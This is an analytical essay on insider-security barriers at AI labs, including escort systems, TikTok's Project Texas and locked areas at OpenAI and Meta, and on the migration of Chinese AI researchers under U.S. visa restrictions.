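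Moving a researcher from Beijing to Vancouver would improve security by putting her and her laptop out of reach of Chinese police during the working day. The company would also have fewer AI researchers in China. But she would keep her Chinese passport and her family ties, and she would still talk to many of the same colleagues, some of them in Beijing. If she later transferred to Redmond on a work visa, the deemed-export rule would normally still treat her as Chinese.

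Some of that talk needs no protection because it is about published work. Metz and Tan report that Microsoft has shared credit with Chinese organizations on at least 92 important papers since 2018. But the same researchers may discuss published and secret work in the same meeting, which is a problem for a lab.

### TikTok and ByteDance

TikTok tried to separate its American business from its Chinese owner. Under a plan called Project Texas, it set up a U.S. subsidiary in 2022 to control American users' data, moved that data to servers run by the American company Oracle, and invited Oracle to inspect its software. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the effort.

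In June 2022 BuzzFeed News reported that recordings of more than 80 internal TikTok meetings indicated that engineers in China had repeatedly opened American users' data. "Everything is seen in China," one employee said. TikTok was still building the barrier when the meetings were recorded, so the recordings are better evidence of why TikTok needed the barrier than of whether the barrier worked.

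Later reports cast more doubt on the barrier. In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that managers sometimes told staff to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels, and that engineers in China updated TikTok's algorithm so often that the American team struggled to check every change. The escorts had the same problem on a smaller scale. The U.S. government told a court that year that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines, and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them.

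Shared office software weakened the split too. The Justice Department said in the same case that TikTok staff had used Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging tool, to send sensitive data about American users to colleagues in China. An employee can do this without stealing a password or meaning any harm.

The division by country also missed misconduct that involved employees on both sides of it. In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees had improperly obtained data about journalists while trying to find out who was leaking to them. It fired four people, two in China and two in the United States.

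Congress eventually gave up on internal barriers. A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A year later, a new joint venture, in which ByteDance kept just under 20 percent, took over American users' data and the retraining of the algorithm on it. Unlike Project Texas, this arrangement changed who was in charge.

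TikTok's dispute was mainly about users' data and control of the algorithm. A Chinese AI company with a research office in California presents a harder problem, because it normally owns what its American team invents. The team has no reason to withhold its work from the parent, except where export rules restrict listed technology. To address Washington's concern, a barrier would have to separate the office from the American labs it hires from.

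No such barrier exists for know-how. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui, who had spent about 17 years at Google, joined ByteDance to lead basic research in its AI group, Seed. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor, so labs there can do little to prevent such moves.

### Restricted spaces at OpenAI and Meta

The Financial Times described locked areas at OpenAI and Meta in November 2026. Nothing in Constantin's account of the report suggests that citizenship decides who gets in, although the areas can look like a division by nationality. OpenAI keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

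Most of the first recruits to Meta's superintelligence team were born in China, though some may have since become citizens of other countries. The team's building is locked to the rest of Meta, but these Chinese-born researchers work inside it and have access to its secrets. According to Metz and Tan, people at Meta joke that new hires in its AI division should know two languages, the company's own programming language and Mandarin. Separating researchers by nationality would require dividing such teams internally.

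Locked rooms help keep out visitors, contractors and curious colleagues, but they protect a project much less if people outside the room can read about it on a screen. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by AsiaOne, reports that OpenAI stored most of its code in one large repository. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The company replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

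AI has made this kind of openness riskier. A thief might once have given up on the repository because it was so dense and complicated, but AI agents can now search it. Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting the recorder at OpenAI, allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An assistant that can read documents on both sides of a barrier can pass information from one side to the other. A lab can reduce this risk by having the assistant answer each person only from documents that person may open. This is harder if the lab has trained the model on its own code and research notes, because it can't easily limit what the model reveals from its training to what each person is allowed to know.

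The June order came closest to dividing an AI lab's staff by nationality. But Lutnick's letter, as published, restricted access to two models. It might not have stopped an American at Anthropic from telling a Chinese colleague how the company had trained those models.

Logins are also hard to keep separate among people who work side by side. Two engineers fixing a bug together look at one screen, and the log records only the one who is signed in. A lab could forbid screen sharing, but then the Chinese engineer would have to describe the bug from memory to a colleague who might not understand it.

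### What a partial barrier is worth

The people who built the escort system have a reasonable defense of it. Erickson accepted that an escort could not stop a foreign engineer from doing harm, but said the arrangement allowed for "a recording and a witness". An escort who became suspicious could end the session and file a report. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, pointed to audit logs and training and called the remaining risk "minimal".

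An imperfect barrier can still be worth having, so Nair's conclusion is too strong. Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance of being noticed in each session. If he needs 20 sessions to copy a large set of files, his chance of being noticed at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, compared with 10 percent if he needs only one session to learn a valuable fact. Partial barriers therefore work much better against bulk copying, such as the theft of weights, than against the leak of a training secret.

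The calculation assumes that each session carries a separate 10 percent chance of catching the thief, which is generous if the witness can't read code. At 1 percent a session, the chance over 20 sessions falls to about 18 percent. The Pentagon's demand for technically qualified escorts may therefore matter more than its demand for longer logs.

A record is also less useful if it reveals a problem too late. The escort who spoke to ProPublica was sure that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before it did damage. Investigators may use a log to identify a thief only a month after the weights were stolen.

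Access records can also protect innocent people. If a training method leaks and a Chinese engineer is suspected, the records may show that she never opened the relevant files. This works only if the lab logs everyone's access. Microsoft told ProPublica that it assumes anyone with access to its live systems can pose a risk, "regardless of location or role". A company that acts on that principle will monitor its American engineers as closely as its Chinese ones. A separate barrier for Chinese engineers then adds much less protection.

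### What a divided lab gives up

Security slows work down, and the labs are racing each other. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI has since accepted some loss of speed. In August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, one of Reuters' sources said. That work strengthens security against everyone, so it is probably a better use of engineers than keeping nationalities apart.

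Congress recognized the same trade-off in the December 2025 defense law. Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program* reproduces a section directing the Pentagon to set security requirements for its AI contractors. These must address the theft of AI systems, which the law defines to include source code, weights and details of the methods behind them. But the defense secretary must also weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development, and tailor the rules to contractors' different tasks.

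The harm to research is harder to see because it consists largely of things people never learn. Suppose an engineer inside the barrier sees the error rate jump during a training run, and a data specialist outside it knows that someone changed a batch of documents that morning. If they can't talk, the lab may spend days looking for a cause that the two of them could have found in ten minutes. Researchers who can't read about failed experiments will also repeat some of them, which is expensive when each one uses thousands of chips.

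Trust suffers most when the lab divides people by nationality. Nobody takes Meta's locked building as a judgment on the character of the executives it keeps out. If a lab excluded only its Chinese engineers from a meeting, everyone would notice, and naturalized colleagues might wonder whether they were next. The lab would also risk a discrimination claim and give any employee whom Beijing threatens another reason not to report it.

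The senators who want Chinese nationals out of sensitive work would have little reason to be satisfied either, because the know-how would still spread. A lab can get most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by dividing access by project, so that each team can open what it needs and little else. It would still have to decide what to do when a sensitive project needs an engineer who is a Chinese citizen.

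## What restrictions cost in talent

Critics of restrictions argue that visa trouble and suspicion push Chinese engineers to China, where they strengthen the country that Washington wants to hold back. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, Simon (2026) called openness the American system's competitive edge and warned that recent limits could weaken the United States more than China.

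The evidence supports a narrower version of that claim. Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 are still there. The bigger risk is that fewer of the next generation will move there.

### Visa policy since 2025

The U.S. government has changed its policy on Chinese students several times. In spring 2025 it terminated the immigration records of several thousand foreign students, then restored them after losing a series of court cases. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced his crackdown on Chinese students' visas that May, but in August President Trump said the country would take 600,000 Chinese students. The State Department said that month that it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas, mostly for crimes and overstays, but did not say how many were held by Chinese students. It does not appear to have carried out the mass revocation Rubio threatened,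 though it still has the power to revoke visas.

An older rule may have kept out more future AI researchers. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which uses civilian research for military purposes, and President Biden kept the ban. Damien Ma of the Carnegie Endowment's Carnegie China called for its repeal in the Washington Post in November 2026, according to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

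Courts have disagreed about the $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, which Trump imposed in September 2025 for workers outside the country. A judge in Washington upheld it that December, but Judge Leo Sorokin struck it down in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) reported the government's failed appeal in July.

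In September, Trump renewed the $100,000 H-1B fee despite the court rulings, in a follow-up proclamation titled *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (The White House, 2026). The administration also added other limits on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*). Around the start of October, a California judge threw out the policies that agencies had used to carry out the fee, because the agencies had skipped required rulemaking steps (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). Employers probably do not have to pay the fee in December 2026, but another ruling could change that.

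The $100,000 fee was never a serious obstacle for a frontier lab. Official guidance exempted people already in the United States who were changing their visa status, which is how a lab usually hires a Chinese student who has just finished a doctorate at Stanford. The fee applied to a researcher recruited from Beijing or Toronto, but a company that pays its researchers a million dollars a year can afford it. Universities, which train the people labs later hire, often can't afford it for a junior professor.

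Longer security checks are harder to avoid by spending money. In June 2025, after pausing new interviews for about three weeks, the State Department began requiring student visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. It extended the check to H-1B applicants that December, and some appointments were delayed by months. Chinese applicants in technical fields may also wait for a separate review by agencies in Washington. These checks apparently remain in force, but the government doesn't publish how long they take for AI researchers.

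The administration does not appear to have opened any route specifically for AI specialists. Biden ordered agencies in 2023 to make immigration easier for them, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The approval rate for the EB-1A, a green card for people of "extraordinary ability" that suits researchers with influential papers, fell from 75 percent near the end of Biden's term to 32 percent by mid-2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Visa category that paved Melania’s path to US citizenship sees ‘huge decline’* (2026).

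Weaker applications may explain some of the drop, and the figures do not separate AI researchers from athletes and actors. But the change affects the labs' problem with export controls as well as their recruiting, because it keeps more of their staff under the deemed-export rule.

Two other changes favor employers with money. Since February 2026, the H-1B lottery has given four entries to a job at the highest of four wage levels and one to a job at the lowest. Frontier labs pay far above the highest level, so their candidates' chances have improved. A company can also sponsor an employee for a "gold card" for $2 million, although applicants born in China still face a long wait.

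| Policy | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect on frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking Chinese students' visas | No mass revocation known | Small so far, but may put off applicants |
| 2020 ban on some Chinese graduate students | In force | Fewer future recruits |
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Renewed in September, but courts have blocked it | Small, even if it returns |
| Longer security checks | Apparently in force | Late arrivals and fewer trips home |
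| EB-1A green cards | Available, with far fewer approvals | More staff remain under export rules |
| H-1B lottery weighted by pay | In force | Better odds for highly paid recruits |

### Fear and returns at universities

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that suspicion drives scientists away. It used the institutions listed on more than 2.3 million papers to identify Chinese-origin scientists who had moved from the United States to China. By 2018, when the China Initiative began, yearly returns had already reached four to five times their 2005–2010 level among junior scientists and three to four times among experienced scientists (those with at least 25 publications). By 2021, the figure was five to six times for both groups in engineering and computer science.

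These are multiples of a small number. Xie and colleagues write that the scientists who had returned were a very small share of all Chinese-American scientists and engineers in the United States. Returns were also rising steadily before 2018, as China spent more on research and more Chinese scientists abroad became available to recruit. The initiative may well have sped up returns, but the multiples do not show by how much.

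Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 35 percent felt unwelcome in the United States. Sixty-one percent had thought about leaving the country. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to U.S. leadership in science.

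The exact percentages are uncertain. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns on this issue, and had no complete list of Chinese-origin scientists from which to draw a random sample. They warn that frightened people may have been more likely to respond, and that respondents may have given the answers they thought others wanted. Both biases would exaggerate the harm. Two similar surveys found much the same, but that supports the results only if those surveys did not share the biases. "Thought about leaving" also includes people who considered it only briefly.

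Government policy was only one reason people were afraid. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent cited investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence. The survey took place during the pandemic, and 83 percent said that someone had insulted them outside work in the previous year.

These results may not apply to lab staff, because every respondent worked at a university. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for more, most of them because they feared legal trouble over mistakes on forms, which an engineer at Anthropic doesn't fill out. But professors of engineering and computer science were among the more fearful groups, and they teach the students labs recruit.

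*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (Wang, 2024) looked for signs of departures among those professors by profiling 1,078 computer scientists of Chinese descent at 108 leading American universities. About half had started since 2018, which Wang took as evidence that mid-career and senior professors had left. But the data are a single snapshot and do not follow anyone who left. Wang also reports that the cumulative number of appointments grew by about 10 percent a year from 2000. At that rate, about 49 percent (1 − 1/1.1⁷) of a faculty would be new after seven years even if no one left. The study therefore doesn't establish whether many professors left.

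### Eighty-seven out of a hundred

Sheehan and Zhuang's December 2025 study is better evidence on who stays, because they followed named individuals. They started with MacroPolo's sample of 675 researchers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference, 100 of whom had first degrees from China and worked or studied at American institutions that year. Six years later, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were in other countries.

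Thirteen departures in six years is about 2.3 percent a year, which is remarkably low for a period that included the China Initiative, a pandemic that nearly closed China's borders, and a boom in Chinese AI. Sheehan told KrASIA he found it "honestly quite surprising". With a sample of 100, the true stay rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent.

A headcount can also understate the loss. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot now makes some of the world's best open models. If Yang had stayed in the United States, China would have had one fewer leading AI company, or at least a different one. But nobody has shown that American suspicion drove him out, and a founder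 may go home simply because he sees a good opportunity there.

A more important limit is that everyone in the study had reached the United States by 2019, so the stay rate can't show whether young people in China still want to come.

### What the 30-to-1 ratio measures

In October 2026 the New York Times reported an even more striking imbalance. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China "made the opposite journey", according to the Straits Times reprint, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes that one researcher as having moved from the United States to China. A reader could easily conclude that one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who stay in America.

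*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), gives the 2022 ratio as 46 "Chinese-origin in U.S. for every 1 U.S.-origin in China". Origin here means the country of a person's first degree, so the ratio compares China-educated researchers working in the United States with U.S.-educated researchers working in China.

Chinese researchers who return home appear in the ratio only if they went to college in America. Someone who graduated from Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Stanford and then took a job in Beijing counts as a Chinese researcher in China. The ratio is good evidence that China attracts few people who went to college in America, but it doesn't measure the share of Chinese researchers who return. It also counts where people worked in 2025, regardless of when they moved there.

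Part of the imbalance is due to group size, because more than four times as many authors in the sample had first degrees from China as from the United States. Carnegie's other figures imply that about 25 percent of the China-educated authors worked in the United States and about 4 percent of the U.S.-educated authors in China. Adjusted for group size, the imbalance is about seven to one.

The rest of the study is more useful than its well-known ratio. Ma and Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, about 40 percent of the total, and compared them with MacroPolo's much smaller 2022 sample. The last row of the table is calculated from the first three.

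| Share of authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All authors: first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| All authors: working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Those working in the United States: first degree from China | 38% | About 42% |
| China-educated authors: working in China | 57% | 69% |
| China-educated authors: working in the United States | About 38% | About 25% |

American institutions therefore rely on Chinese researchers as much as ever, even though a much smaller share of Chinese researchers now works in the United States. This is possible because the total number of China-educated authors has grown so fast. NeurIPS accepted roughly twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of China-educated authors in the United States almost certainly rose too.

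The Economist's separate count at the same conference matches on how many stay in China, but its figure for American institutions is lower, at 35 percent, so it is uncertain whether the Chinese share there has risen or fallen since 2022. The increase in the number staying in China is much better established. However, pressure on Chinese academics to publish at the conference may have drawn in many authors who would never have considered leaving, so some of the increase may not reflect a change in migration.

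### Why fearful researchers stay

Someone can be afraid, think about leaving and still be in the same job six years later. Moving to China may mean taking children out of an American school, asking a spouse to change careers and giving up a project halfway through. A professor who answered the survey on a bad day in 2022 may have considered these difficulties and decided to stay.

The studies also cover different people. Xie and colleagues surveyed professors in every science, many of whom depend on federal grants. Sheehan and Zhuang followed leading AI researchers, who had unusually good job options in America during an AI boom. An AI professor who no longer wants to deal with the government's disclosure rules can join Google, but a plant biologist has fewer alternatives.

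A fivefold rise in returns is also compatible with a high stay rate, so headlines about an exodus and headlines about high retention can describe the same workforce. If, for illustration, two in 1,000 scientists used to go home each year and ten in 1,000 do now, returns have risen fivefold, but 99 percent still stay each year.

Reports of individual departures are even weaker evidence of the rate. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) draws from all fields and includes a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of a plant identification app. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back. Journalists cover most departures by famous researchers but rarely write about people who stay in the same job.

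Pressure from Washington is only one reason researchers leave. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma described the shift as both a push and a pull, crediting China with a "formidable" AI industry. CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a commentary by a Financial Times writer, argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. A friendlier visa policy would reduce some of the push, but not the appeal of employers such as DeepSeek.

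### Students who never come

A lab knows when a senior researcher resigns, but it has no record of a student who never applied because they read about visa revocations in 2025 and accepted a place at Peking University.

When fewer Chinese students enroll in U.S. doctoral programs, the loss to American labs takes years to show. Suppose the labs hire 90 new Chinese graduates of these programs each year, and a doctorate takes six years. If a third of the Chinese students who would have enrolled each year from 2026 stay home instead, the labs will still hire 90 a year through 2031. From 2032 they will hire 60 a year, and by the end of 2036 they will have hired 150 fewer people in total. A study of how many researchers already in America stay there would miss this loss, because it wouldn't count students who never came.

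The Carnegie figures for 2025 are a poor test of the effects of Trump's second term because they reflect earlier policies. Experts cited by IANS point out that many of the researchers in the sample probably decided to study or work in America several years ago, before the recent visa restrictions and cuts to research funding.

Enrollment figures can signal a loss of talent earlier, but they are a crude measure. The number of Chinese students at American colleges and universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, as Simon notes, and fell to about 266,000 by the 2024–25 academic year. Much of the drop came during the pandemic, and the total includes undergraduates in every subject. A count of new Chinese doctoral students in machine learning would be much more informative.

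Faculty decisions can also slowly reduce the supply of talent, because a professor who avoids federal grants has less money to train students. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 86 percent said recruiting top international students had become harder than five years earlier. *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien 2026) still calls the United States the premier destination for scientists and high-achieving students, but the editor warns in an accompanying note that student-visa restrictions could reduce the supply of skilled immigrants.

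Some of the students who stay in China would have returned after American doctorates anyway, so keeping them out of the United States is not always a gain for China's labs at America's expense. But China no longer needs these American-trained returnees. Hoover Institution (2026) traced the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven foundational papers and found that more than half had never held an affiliation outside China, so barring Chinese students from American universities would not have stopped DeepSeek from hiring most of its team. Most of those who had trained in the United States had gone back, but this is unsurprising because the sample includes only people who worked for a Chinese company.

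The separation could also deprive the United States of knowledge. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a researcher named Li at RSIS, a school of international affairs in Singapore, who expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, referring to know-how that isn't written down. Security officials would welcome less of it reaching China from America. But Chinese labs now make discoveries too, and an American lab can learn from the people who worked on them only if some of those people come.

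### Qian Xuesen

People who warn about driving talent away nearly always cite Qian Xuesen, also spelled Tsien Hsue-shen. Qian came to the United States in 1935, studied at MIT and Caltech, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War and applied for U.S. citizenship in 1949.

In 1950 the FBI accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied, and the government took away his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. For the next five years the government sought to deport him as a Communist while refusing to let him go because of what he knew. It let him leave in 1955, during talks with Beijing over Americans held in China. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, called his treatment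 "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead the development of China's missiles.

Qian's case shows that suspicion can help bring about the loss it is supposed to prevent. He had been settled in California and working on American weapons, and officials never established that he was a spy. The government kept his papers and waited five years for his knowledge to go out of date, but his tacit knowledge still made him enormously valuable to China when he arrived.

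We can't tell from one case how often this happens. People remember Qian because he was exceptional, and they rarely cite the scientists who lost their clearances and found other work in America. We also can't know what China would have achieved without him. The Soviet Union supplied missiles and advisers in the late 1950s, so China would probably have built a missile force anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

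The comparison with AI is weaker still because China in 1955 had very few people who could do Qian's job. China now has about 51,000 active AI researchers and the United States about 14,000, according to Digital Science figures cited by ifeng (凤凰网). One more returnee will usually matter much less than Qian did. People like Yang Zhilin are exceptions, but nobody can reliably identify them when they apply for a student visa.

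### The argument that restrictions are cheap

A supporter of restrictions can accept most of this and still think the loss of talent is small. American labs pay very well, with Meta reportedly offering some researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. They also have far more computing power than labs elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang, who want the United States to welcome Chinese researchers, count its major advantage in advanced chips among its strengths. Researchers who want to train the largest models have few other places to do it. If 87 of 100 leading researchers stayed through the China Initiative, most would probably tolerate a questionnaire or a locked server room.

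That argument is persuasive for narrow restrictions. In the imaginary lab with 300 PRC nationals, ten have access to the model weights. At the departure rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's study, the lab would lose about seven of the 300 each year without any new rule. If it moved the ten to other work at the same pay and two quit, it could replace those two. The damage to trust might be greater than the loss of staff, though a rule that covered every nationality would limit it.

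Supporters of restrictions can also give less weight to losses that appear late. Anyone who expects AI systems to do most AI research within a few years has little reason to worry about a shortage of new doctorates in 2032. But they should worry more about losing experienced researchers now, because those researchers' work would matter most during the years that decide the AI race. On that view, a ban that removed researchers from the labs this year would be disastrous, while fewer student visas would do little harm.

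The argument fails for broad restrictions because the high stay rate depends on what researchers are allowed to do. Sheehan and Zhuang measured it while Chinese researchers could generally work on their employers' best models. A large computing cluster gives researchers no reason to stay if they are barred from using it, and high pay may not keep ambitious young researchers who are shut out of meetings where their colleagues are making discoveries. Some would take less sensitive jobs in America, and others would move to Canada, Britain or Singapore. But those who most wanted to keep training frontier models would have a strong reason to choose China.
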